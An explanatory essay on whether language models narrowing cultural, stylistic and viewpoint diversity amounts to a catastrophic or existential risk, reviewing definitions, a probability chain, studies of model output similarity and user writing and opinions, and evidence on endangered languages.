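# Is the loss of cultural and viewpoint diversity through language models a catastrophic or existential risk?

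## What the claim says and what would make it true

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that produce text. Given a passage, a model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers first train a model to predict text from a vast body of human writing, then adjust it in a stage called post-training to give the kind of answer they prefer. People rely on such models for a growing share of academic writing, journalism and Wikipedia articles, according to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026).

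A few language models answer questions from a very large number of people. If the answers resemble one another, the people who rely on them may come to write alike, and perhaps to think alike. Researchers use the term "homogenisation" when texts, ideas, beliefs or values become more alike across people, groups or models. Much of the research on it concerns fairness, creativity or the range of knowledge that people can reach. Some writers argue that homogenisation could also contribute to a catastrophe for civilisation, possibly a permanent one. Whether they are right depends partly on how we define "diversity" and "existential", since each has several meanings.

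### Four meanings of diversity

The narrowest meaning of diversity is variety within one model's answers, which can be measured by asking it the same question a hundred times and counting the different replies. Variety between models is separate. If ten companies' models each always recommend a different novel, no single model's answers vary, but readers as a whole still hear of ten novels. However, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how models respond to open-ended requests, found that different leading models often give very similar answers. Someone who consults several models may therefore gain little by it, and so may a developer who trains a new model on the outputs of several old ones.

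The other two meanings concern people. Variety within a society is the range of views, tastes and customs that its members hold or can choose from. Variety between societies is how much societies differ from one another. In *The Fate of Culture*, an essay on globalisation, the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that these two often move in opposite directions. When one society sells a new kind of artwork to another, people in the buying society have more to choose from, but the two societies become more alike.

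Diversity can rise within each country while it stays the same or falls in the world as a whole. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) borrows a measure from ecology, the effective number of species. If the shares of the different types in a population are p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and the effective number is exp(H), the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy. In a world of two equally large countries, where everyone in the first holds view A on how to bring up children and everyone in the second holds view B, the effective number of views is 1 in each country and 2 in the world. If both populations then take advice from the same even-handed model and each splits evenly between A and B, the number rises to 2 in each country and stays at 2 in the world, but the countries no longer differ. If the model instead favours A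 and both countries end up nine-tenths A, the effective number is about 1.4 everywhere, up from 1 in each country and down from 2 in the world.

This arithmetic does not settle what to count. Rios-Sialer notes that a model can use a wide vocabulary and still convey the same meaning each time. The catastrophe claim is mostly about viewpoint diversity, the range of positions that a population or a set of models expresses on contested questions, and counting distinct words would not measure that. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) comes closer, since its method groups the claims in a model's answers by meaning and measures the variety of the groups. Cowen adds variety over time. A culture can be uniform at any one moment and still change fast. For a claim about permanent loss, a varied culture that has stopped changing may be more worrying than a uniform one that still changes.

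### What counts as a catastrophe

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) describes a global catastrophic risk as one that could bring death and destruction on a global scale. *Title 6* of the U.S. Code (2022) has a looser test, which covers events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Neither definition requires the damage to be permanent, so civilisation could still recover from a global catastrophe.

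Humanity cannot recover from an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition includes outcomes where people survive. One of Bostrom's examples is a static social order that permanently stops all progress, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. He also includes "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything of value. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. The American statute uses a narrower definition, which covers only human extinction. Under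 that definition, the loss of diversity could hardly be an existential risk unless it led to extinction indirectly.

Bostrom also considered a very similar case, listing "stifling cultural or religious eras", even worldwide ones, among the risks that humanity can endure, provided that they pass. On this view, a worldwide narrowing of thought would be grave but not existential, unless something prevented it from ending. For the static social order, he suggested that advanced surveillance or mind control might do this by making a world government immune to revolt.

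The usual word for such fixity is lock-in, a state in which a belief, value or institution is dominant and nobody can in practice dislodge it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes lock-in events as moments when distributions of power, values or institutions become effectively permanent. It also gives an example in which lost diversity does lasting damage without amounting to an existential catastrophe. A future society could set up a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. But the government would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower civilisation's value by 5% at all future times. Setting it up would be worse overall, because a 99% chance of the full value is worth more than a certainty of 95% of it. Still,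 a 5% loss is not drastic, so it counts as a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is that falls short of existential catastrophe. The 5% is an assumption of the example, and it covers the authoritarian control as well as the lost diversity.

The boundary is less sharp than these definitions suggest. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to. One open question is whether to judge a catastrophe by how the future turned out or by how far its prospects fell at the time. The two standards can lead to different conclusions about slow cultural change. A society's prospects could fall far enough to count as an existential catastrophe while daily life carried on and nobody noticed. If the outcome is what counts, that society has suffered one only if the good future never arrives.

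Homogenisation might also be a risk factor, meaning a condition that does not itself cause a catastrophe but makes others more likely or harder to survive. *Existential risk factor*, following Ord's book, defines an existential risk factor as something that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. A population that agrees too readily might, for instance, be slow to notice an unrelated danger. The claim that homogenisation is a risk factor is weaker than the claim that it destroys the future, and easier to defend.

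Some writers use "existential" in a different sense. In *AI Is an Existential Threat*, an essay that Scientific American reprinted, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2023) argues that AI endangers abilities that people regard as essential to being human. People who let AI decide whom to hire or who should get a loan will, he argues, slowly get worse at making those decisions. Recommendation systems replace chance discoveries with prediction. If chatbots put an end to the student essay, teachers lose a tool for teaching critical thought. Eisikovits says the species will survive all this, and he thinks it is a mistake to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons. Part of his case against that comparison is now outdated, since he wrote that AI could carry out only specific tasks and was far from being able to plan, but his worry about judgement does not depend on that premise. He ends with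 T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper. Bostrom had used the same word for an irrevocable loss of almost everything valuable, which is very different from what Eisikovits means. Evidence that people are losing practice at judgement supports Eisikovits directly, but it supports the catastrophe claim only if several more steps are added to the argument.

### The argument in its most explicit form

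Ian Rios-Sialer, an independent researcher in San Francisco, does use "existential" for risks of catastrophe. In a paper that first appeared in January 2026, he urges the field of AI safety to make homogenisation central to its work, and he makes two arguments about existential risks in a short passage.

The first argument starts from storytelling, which Rios-Sialer counts among the oldest and most powerful human technologies. He cites reports of psychosis linked to AI use as evidence that language models can already affect minds deeply. If models keep providing too little diversity, he argues, people will become less able to interpret their own experience and consider alternatives. Each loss looks small, but together they amount to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over their culture, and eventually lead to knowledge collapse (a lasting decline in what a society knows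 and uses), weaker innovation and a poorer human experience.

The second argument draws on the precedent of social networks, which are simpler than today's AI and have already done great damage. Their recommendation algorithms standardise and narrow what people discuss and foster echo chambers, which amplifies polarisation and misinformation. In some cases, he writes, this has escalated into violence and even genocide. AI that is more powerful and more deeply embedded in people's lives could do more damage.

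Most of the paper's own work is on showing that models reduce diversity, a step that comes before either argument. It defines homogenisation mathematically and tests the definition on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older, smaller Anthropic model. Asked about 200 times for a brief, realistic love story about a nurse, the model nearly always wrote about a heterosexual couple, and the nurse was usually a woman, almost always named Sarah. Other AI models scored each story from 0 to 1 on whether "the nurse is male", and the average was 0.017. This is good evidence of a strong default in one model on one prompt. The test involved no human readers, so it cannot show that anyone's view of nurses changed.

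For everything after that, Rios-Sialer relies on other people's work. He cites one source for the shrinking of imagination, another for disempowerment and a third for knowledge collapse, but does not explain how one leads to the next. His link between many small losses and a large one is the word "eventually". Neither argument includes a probability or an explanation of what would prevent a recovery.

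Another difficulty with the social media precedent is that echo chambers make people more alike within each group while the groups move apart. The violence he describes therefore arises where differences between groups, or at least hostility between them, are growing. A single model that gave everyone the same answers might make that kind of conflict less likely. Bostrom also uses genocide as his example of a disaster that is terminal but local. The precedent shows that a commercial information system can contribute to mass killing, which is reason enough for concern, but a further argument is needed to show that one could cause a worldwide and permanent loss.

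Rios-Sialer considers some homogenisation healthy, such as when developers train every model to avoid toxic answers. But he worries that this training also removes variety that nobody meant to lose. Anyone defending the thesis therefore has to specify which variety matters for civilisation, because a general fall in some diversity score would not show this.

### Five steps from similar answers to permanent loss

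Homogenisation would cause an existential catastrophe by the direct route only if five conditions held. The table gives each condition an invented probability, assuming all those above it hold. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and they are included only to illustrate the reasoning.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Chance that every step so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models give a narrower range of answers than people would | 0.9 | 90% |
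| 2. People who use the models take on the narrower range | 0.6 | 54% |
| 3. The narrowing reaches beliefs and values as well as wording | 0.3 | 16.2% |
| 4. The resulting harm is civilisation-wide | 0.1 | 1.62% |
| 5. The harm is permanent | 0.1 | 0.162% |

The product is about 0.16%, or one chance in 600. Without the fifth step it is 1.6%, which is the chance of a worldwide harm whether or not civilisation later recovers. Someone can be nearly certain that models have a narrowing effect, as the first row assumes, and still think the catastrophe very unlikely. Researchers also tend to state the middle of the chain as a conditional. For example, *What and Whose Knowledge?* says that a lack of diversity in AI outputs could reduce the diversity of collective knowledge if people come to rely on AI for the tasks in question.

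Multiplying the probabilities of a series of premises can understate a risk, because the disaster may happen even if one of the premises is false. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which estimates a different AI risk this way, discusses this fault among others. Carlsmith accepts that it applies to his own estimates and calls them lower bounds. It applies here too. If hospitals, banks and governments all depended on systems that made the same mistake on the same day, the harm could be very wide without any change in what people believe, so step 3 would not be needed. If this second route had a 1% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, independently of the first, the total would be 1 − (0.99838 × 0.99), or about 1.2%, seven times the figure in the table. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the general rule that a disaster requiring several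 conditions together is at most as probable as the least likely of them, while a disaster that any one condition could cause is at least as probable as the most likely.

Steps can also depend on one another, so it is misleading to estimate each one separately. The 0.1 for permanence should be an estimate for a world in which steps 1 to 4 have already happened. Few people in that world may still hold the views that a recovery would need, so 0.5 might be a fairer figure, which would raise the product to 0.8%. But a harm that affects all of civilisation would also be hard to overlook and might provoke a strong effort to undo it, which would make permanence less likely.

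Splitting an argument into more steps also tends to lower its estimated probability because, as Carlsmith notes, people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Ten steps at 0.8 each give about 11%, however sound the argument is. But with too few steps, or a direct guess at the conclusion, people can easily overlook how many things have to go wrong together.

The table also leaves out homogenisation's effect as a risk factor. If homogenisation raised the chance of some other existential catastrophe from 10% to 10.5%, that increase of 0.5 percentage points would be three times the whole product for the direct route. Counting this risk would not require showing that sameness by itself can ruin the future.

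## How language models narrow writing and opinion

Researchers can test the early steps of the argument directly by comparing the range of models' answers with the range of people's, or by having people write with and without a model and comparing the results. Nearly all of this work dates from after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and far more of it concerns wording than beliefs.

### Why models' answers come out alike

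Language models learn from collected text, and some groups of people have written far more of that text than others. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review published in Trends in Cognitive Sciences in March 2026, argues that models' answers therefore lean towards the norms and views of English speakers, rich countries and well-off people. If so, cultures that converge on those answers would move towards these groups' views rather than the average of world opinion, and some would have to change much more than others.

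The review also blames prediction itself, since a model trained to predict the next word favours whatever usually comes next, but some of the loss comes from how the system picks words. A model that had learned the frequencies perfectly and picked each word at its learned frequency would produce rare words as often as people do. Suppose a model gives "river" a 60% probability of following "Time is a", "thief" 30% and "loom" 10%. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes, but at T = 0.5 "river" rises to 78% and "loom" falls to 2%. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely words, up to a chosen total probability. With that total at 0.9, "loom" never appears.

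Post-training narrows the answers further. Developers ask human raters which of two answers is better, then train the model towards the kind they prefer. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers. In its standard form, a scoring model learns a score r for each answer, such that the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The best trade-off multiplies each answer's earlier probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the gap in scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With the two answers equally likely at first and β at 0.1, a common setting,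 the model ends up giving A 98% of the time, so the 40% who preferred B would rarely see it. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it shifts the answers in the same direction.

An experiment in Vishakh Padmakumar and He He's *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* supports this account. People wrote argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than the others, while those written with plain GPT-3 were about as varied as those written alone, as The Stanford Daily's *The great smoothing* (2026) recounts. Both models had learned to predict text, so prediction alone cannot explain the difference.

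The scoring models seem to make the problem worse on questions where tastes differ. *Artificial Hivemind*, the study of open-ended requests, collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and compared them with the scoring models' ratings. The models matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality.

Rival companies' models may resemble each other because they are made in similar ways. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares chatbots' legal judgements with people's, notes that companies draw on overlapping collections of web pages such as Common Crawl, use the same basic design, train for the same prediction task and adjust their models afterwards by similar methods. *Artificial Hivemind* suggests that some models may also have learned from text that other models wrote, but leaves the question open because companies do not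 publish enough about their training for outsiders to check.

### How alike the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* took 100 open-ended requests from logs of real conversations and had each model answer each request 50 times. It converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts score near 0. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a short description of a range of iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

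In the study's most prominent example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The paper originally reported that the 1,250 answers fell into just two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute that description. They took existing answers to the same request from 43 of the original project's models and had an AI model label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 90.2% of answers, a thief in 4.5%, and weaving, supposedly the second cluster, in 3.3%. In 750 fresh answers from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, the river's share was 80.5%. Both sets of answers had one dominant comparison and many rarer ones. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this example makes models look more uniform than they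 usually are. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* refers only to two visually prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot of the data.

Their objection to the similarity scores matters more. *Artificial Hivemind* compared the scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which Schaeffer and colleagues found had a median similarity of about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher, because they share a subject and a vocabulary. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as a river and a thief. Those pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8. *Artificial Hivemind* reported that 61% of its same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers therefore exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as answers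 that express different ideas, which is a real difference but a much smaller one than the original comparison suggested.

Neither study shows what people would have written. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a large group of human writers might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online for answers, but discarded the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

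Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, do compare models with people, but on simpler tasks. They gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests. The tasks were to list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a fork, to build a chain of up to 20 associations from a starting word, and to name ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. For the main analysis, they kept one model from each of seven companies so that near-copies would not inflate the result. They then measured the distance between each pair of answers, where 0 means the same meaning and higher numbers mean greater difference.

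| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

By convention, an effect above 0.8 standard deviations is large. The models were about as original as the people when judged one at a time, and slightly better on two of the tests. The researchers saw the sameness only when they compared the models with one another. The gap shrank to 1.1 standard deviations when they counted only one-word uses for the objects, so part of it came from the form of the answers. Answers from people who took the tests before chatbots were common gave broadly similar results, so hidden AI use is unlikely to have distorted the human data.

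A side test suggests that switching to another company's model would hardly help. Wenger and Kenett compared five of Meta's Llama models with the seven unrelated models and found average distances of 0.441 and 0.445, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With so few models, the test could have missed a modest difference. The study also used models from 2024, all given the same generic instruction to be a helpful assistant, while the human participants brought their own histories to the task.

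Asking for more variety helps up to a point, though it seems easier to get varied wording out of a model than varied ideas. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as bold as possible and promised them $200 for the top score, the average distance on the uses test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well short of the human 0.738. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for metaphors. The best, which cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, nearly tripled one measure of how widely the embeddings spread. But the effective number of ideas, a measure ecologists use to count species, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to steer models away from obvious ideas. Individual ideas became more novel, but different models' solutions stayed similar, mostly centered on digital technology.

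Each of these measurements describes models at one point in time. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) points out that earlier research had not tracked the trend across generations of models, and that more capable models might fit their answers better to the context and so give more varied ones. For the models tested so far, however, the first step of the argument is fairly well supported on creative tasks.

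### What happens to people's style

A model can affect people's writing even when they don't copy whole answers from it. For the 2020 paper *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Kenneth Arnold and colleagues asked people to caption photographs with and without a phone keyboard that suggested the next word. The captions written with suggestions were shorter and more predictable. The Stanford Daily gives the example of writers who accepted "man" where they might otherwise have typed "hitter" or "baseball player".

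*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), the largest study of style so far, draws on more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, scientific papers and political speeches. Zhivar Sourati, the lead author of the review, and other colleagues published it in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026. In the observational part of the study, the variance of writing complexity dropped sharply after ChatGPT's launch, meaning that simple and elaborate texts moved closer together, and heavier AI use then predicted lower variance. Variance also fell in local news, but AI use did not predict the fall there.

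The study's headline figure, a fall of 21–50% in the variance of complexity, comes from a separate experiment. The researchers had three older models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, rewrite 1,000 Reddit texts and 1,000 scientific ones under a range of instructions. The effect depended on the task. Llama 3 halved the variance of the Reddit texts when asked to rephrase them, but slightly increased the variance of the scientific texts when asked only to fix their grammar. The figure therefore describes what happens when a model rewrites an entire collection of texts, and does not show that the world's writing has already lost that much variety.

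Rewriting mostly preserved the content but weakened the evidence of who had written it. In 87% of cases, the original and rewritten texts had a meaning-similarity score above 0.95, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press notice. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* trained programs to guess writers' age, gender, personality, political affiliation and moral values from their texts, and the programs' accuracy score fell by about six points out of 100 after rewriting. The programs still did better than chance, but when they were wrong, they more often classified writers as older people, men and Democrats.

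Similar changes appear in languages other than English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language, all from before ChatGPT, and compared the model's endings with the journalists'. In the English sample, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with that meaning were among the words most overrepresented in the model's endings in 24 of the 34 languages, including unrelated ones such as Finnish, Turkish and Chinese.

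Juzek then looked for each language's 20 most overused words in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages. The average change across all 34 was a rise of 15.1%, while comparison words fell by 4.5%. Results ranged from a rise of 89% in Romanian to a fall of 33% in Persian. With 50 words per language, the average rise was 9.9%. Juzek avoids strong causal claims because the mix of news sites in the data changes from year to year and many of the words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT. Juzek adds that the spread of the same few concepts does not mean that languages are becoming more alike overall.

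The spread of words typical of AI is a poor measure of lost variety. A smaller study, *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025), compared English online news from 2018 and 2024. Such words had become more frequent, yet two measures of vocabulary variety barely changed and a third rose. Journalists may have started using "emphasize" more without dropping other words. *AI is changing how we write and speak* (Axios, 2026) reports that "delve" and "meticulous", also typical of AI, now come up more often in everyday conversation. That is good evidence that language models influence people's vocabulary, but it does not necessarily mean that people's opinions have changed.

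### What happens to people's ideas

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) examined content as well as style. Participants wrote eight-sentence stories, some alone and others with the option of first asking a model for either one three-sentence idea or up to five. Independent readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the model but the group produces a narrower range of stories. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* describes the same pattern in later experiments with other tasks, including collaborative storytelling.

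The usual explanation is that the ideas that come to mind depend on the cues around a person, which ordinarily differ from one person to the next. Sourati and colleagues argue that a model disrupts this by giving millions of people the same prompts and completions.

Pooled evidence suggests that using AI makes people's output modestly more alike. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found that AI use increased similarity by 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score for AI-assisted work would be higher than one for unassisted work about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The result held when the researchers varied their analysis, and publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only positive results, did not explain it. A longer version of the same work,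 *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), reports stronger effects when the task limited the range of sensible ideas than when people could suggest almost anything.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier meta-analysis, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel's *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), put the loss of diversity at 0.86 standard deviations, more than twice the later estimate. Both figures are well below the gaps of 1.4 to 2.2 that Wenger and Kenett found between models and people. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect a smaller effect when people write with a model, because they reject some suggestions, alter others and add their own material. Padmakumar and He found that the sameness of the essays in their study came mainly from the text that InstructGPT contributed, while the sentences people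 wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* suggests that an effect too subtle to notice in one case could matter once very many people use similar systems. Widespread use does spread a small effect to almost everyone, but it doesn't make the effect larger. If AI makes each pair of writers slightly more alike, a world of AI users is also only slightly more alike. For the effect to grow, it has to accumulate over time, as when people imitate each other's AI-assisted work or new models are trained on it.

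The effect would also matter more if it outlasted the use of the tool. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) tested this with 61 college students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days while the rest worked unaided. All of them were tested without ChatGPT on the seventh day and again after 30 days. By then the ChatGPT users' gain in creativity had vanished, but their ideas were still more alike than the control group's. The 3,302 ideas in the experiment came from only 61 people, and a month is a very short time for studying cultural change. The ChatGPT users may also simply have remembered some of the same suggestions, as students might after taking the same course. De Rooij and Biskjaer also see signs of persistence in their wider set of studies, but say only that homogenisation "may persist".

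An MIT experiment is weaker evidence that language models make people think alike than its publicity implies. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 students write essays with ChatGPT, with Google Search or with no tools, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Chayka (2025), in the New Yorker column *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts*, presents the experiment as evidence of converging thought. The ChatGPT users' essays did resemble one another, but the sample was small, and the model's wording could have made the essays more alike without changing what the students believed.

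### What happens to culture and opinion

In most of these experiments, the participants share roughly the same culture. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha compared two cultures in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025). They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without autocomplete suggestions from a model. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than they saved the Indians, and they moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles. A description of biryani, for example, might lose its particular ingredients and gain a general phrase about rich flavours. This shift reduces variety between societies, as one would expect from the skew in training data. But the study observed it only within a single writing session, and Indian writers who accept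 a generic description of biryani still know its ingredients.

Whether models also change opinions depends first on which opinions they tend to express. Sourati and colleagues collect evidence that models mostly reproduce mainstream or socially approved views, often those of Western, educated and wealthy societies. A model can argue other positions on request, but when a user asks it to speak for a particular group, it often gives roughly the group's average view and leaves out the disagreements within it. Someone who asks a model what farmers or Muslims think may conclude that all farmers or all Muslims think alike.

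The most direct tests of influence use deliberately slanted writing assistants. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, and others used an assistant set up to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. The assistant's slant appeared both in the posts and in a survey of the writers' own attitudes, which they completed afterwards without the assistant. The posts alone would be weak evidence that opinions shifted, since people may accept a suggestion out of convenience.

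Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same kind of shift in two further experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024). Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them about the bias did not remove its influence. These results indicate that writing with an AI assistant can somewhat change a person's opinion, as well as their wording, without them realizing it.

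Still, the experiments measure persuasion, which is different from homogenisation. If a model favours some position on a scale and each user moves a tenth of the way towards it, the people furthest away move the most, so the distance between any two users shrinks by 10% and the variance of opinion by 19%. If everyone instead moves by the same amount in the same direction, the average changes but the spread does not. And if half the population uses an assistant slanted one way and the other half uses one slanted the other way, opinions can move further apart. Slanted assistants make a society more uniform only if most of them lean in the same direction and they move people who disagree with them more than those who already agree.

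The experiments also differ from ordinary use. The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant, whereas a commercial assistant may express no view on a contested question or may present several. Participants were surveyed soon after writing, so the results don't show whether their new attitudes lasted. On the other hand, they used the assistant briefly and on a single topic, while many people now use one every day. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

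The evidence is strongest for style, where rewriting experiments and changes in published text both suggest narrowing, although vocabulary as a whole has not clearly shrunk. For ideas, controlled experiments consistently find that AI use makes people's work more alike, but the size of the effect varies, and only a few small tests have checked whether it lasts after people stop using the tool. There is little evidence that values are converging across whole populations. The experiments with slanted assistants show that models can change individual attitudes, but they did not measure change across a society. Measuring that would take years of surveys in communities that adopted AI at different speeds, and a way to separate AI's influence from that of schools, migration and other media.

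## Whether the disappearance of languages and cultures is itself a catastrophe

Whole languages are already disappearing, often along with much of their speakers' culture. If that loss is bad enough in itself to count as a catastrophe, nobody has to show that sameness leads to some further disaster. Some writers on AI call the danger "cultural omnicide". They argue that Western, and especially American, culture dominates the text language models learn from while most other cultures barely appear in it, and that about 90% of human culture could soon die unless somebody intervenes.

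The proposed mechanism starts with internet access. Global platforms offer remote communities entertainment more gripping than local customs, so young people stop learning the customs. Unrecorded practices never reach the training data, and models then spread only the worldviews found online. The main example is the Marubo, a people of about 2,000 in the Brazilian Amazon, who got fast internet in September 2023 through Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite service. Within nine months, according to this account, young Marubo had stopped learning to make traditional body paint and jewellery.

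### The Marubo and the internet

The Marubo story comes from a New York Times report of June 2024, which described teenagers constantly on their phones, gossip, scams and minors watching pornography. Other outlets then claimed that the tribe was addicted to pornography, which the Times denied. The Marubo sued, and a California judge dismissed the case, according to The Independent's *Judge dismisses Indigenous Amazon tribe's lawsuit against the New York Times* (2025). The suit alleged that the reporter had spent less than 48 hours in the village, though he wrote that he had spent a week with the tribe. Two of the plaintiffs, who had helped bring in the connection, said it had been useful for emergency medicine and children's education. 404 Media reports that the Marubo were using the internet well before Starlink, so the nine months are not a clean comparison of life before and after internet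 access.

The reported changes came from phones, group chats and social media, not from language models. In the proposed mechanism, a custom's absence from the training data is also a result of its decline. Models would be a cause only if their use led people to give up customs they would otherwise have kept, and the Marubo case contains no example of that.

### How much was disappearing anyway

Cultures are hard to count, so researchers usually count languages instead, though a people can keep many of its customs after changing its language. According to figures from the catalogue Ethnologue in Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026), 44% of the 7,159 languages in use are endangered, 49% are stable, and 7% have the backing of governments, schools and the media. Losing 90% of all languages would mean losing every endangered language and about 93% of the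 stable ones.

In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (2021), Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues forecast a smaller loss. They analysed 6,511 spoken languages and predicted that, without intervention, at least 1,500 of them (23%) would have no native speakers left by the end of the century. They cite a loss of 90% within a century only as the most pessimistic prediction anyone has made. Their own forecast rests mainly on demography. Once children stop learning a language, its last native speakers have already been born, so their ages indicate roughly when the language will have none left. The forecast is conservative in one respect, since it assumes that languages children still learn will stay safe.

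The study appeared a year before ChatGPT, so these numbers don't reflect any effect of language models. It compared 51 possible influences on endangerment. Languages with few speakers were most at risk, and the risk was also higher where roads were denser and where people spent more years at school. Languages that bordered many others were less endangered on average, so contact with neighbouring languages did not seem to be a threat. This may be because people in such places often speak several languages without giving up their own. Together, these factors explain only 34% of the variation in endangerment, and the study leaves out much of the history, such as massacres and the punishment of people for speaking their language.

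If contact alone does not endanger a language, then meeting American culture through a chatbot may not either. Schools and roads probably harm local languages by tying people's prospects to a dominant one. A model that answers well only in English might have a similar effect, while one that also worked in the local language might be more like contact with multilingual neighbours.

### What language models might add

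Models still serve small languages badly, though they have improved fast. *Nsanku* (2026), a study of Ghanaian languages, cites an early test on 204 languages in which ChatGPT translated worse than conventional systems in 84.1% of cases.

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat beat one such system, Meta's NLLB-200, in 94.8% of comparisons across 40 languages, although the judge was another OpenAI model.

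A harder test shows how uneven the progress is. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, had models translate English passages through four other languages and back into English, then counted how many kept their meaning largely intact. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 97% of passages when all the languages had plenty of digital text and 59% when some had little. On the chain that included Quechua and Guarani, it succeeded on 40%, and no other model managed more than 15%. A single translation would go better, because errors build up over five. But Quechua and Guarani each have millions of speakers, and most endangered languages have far fewer.

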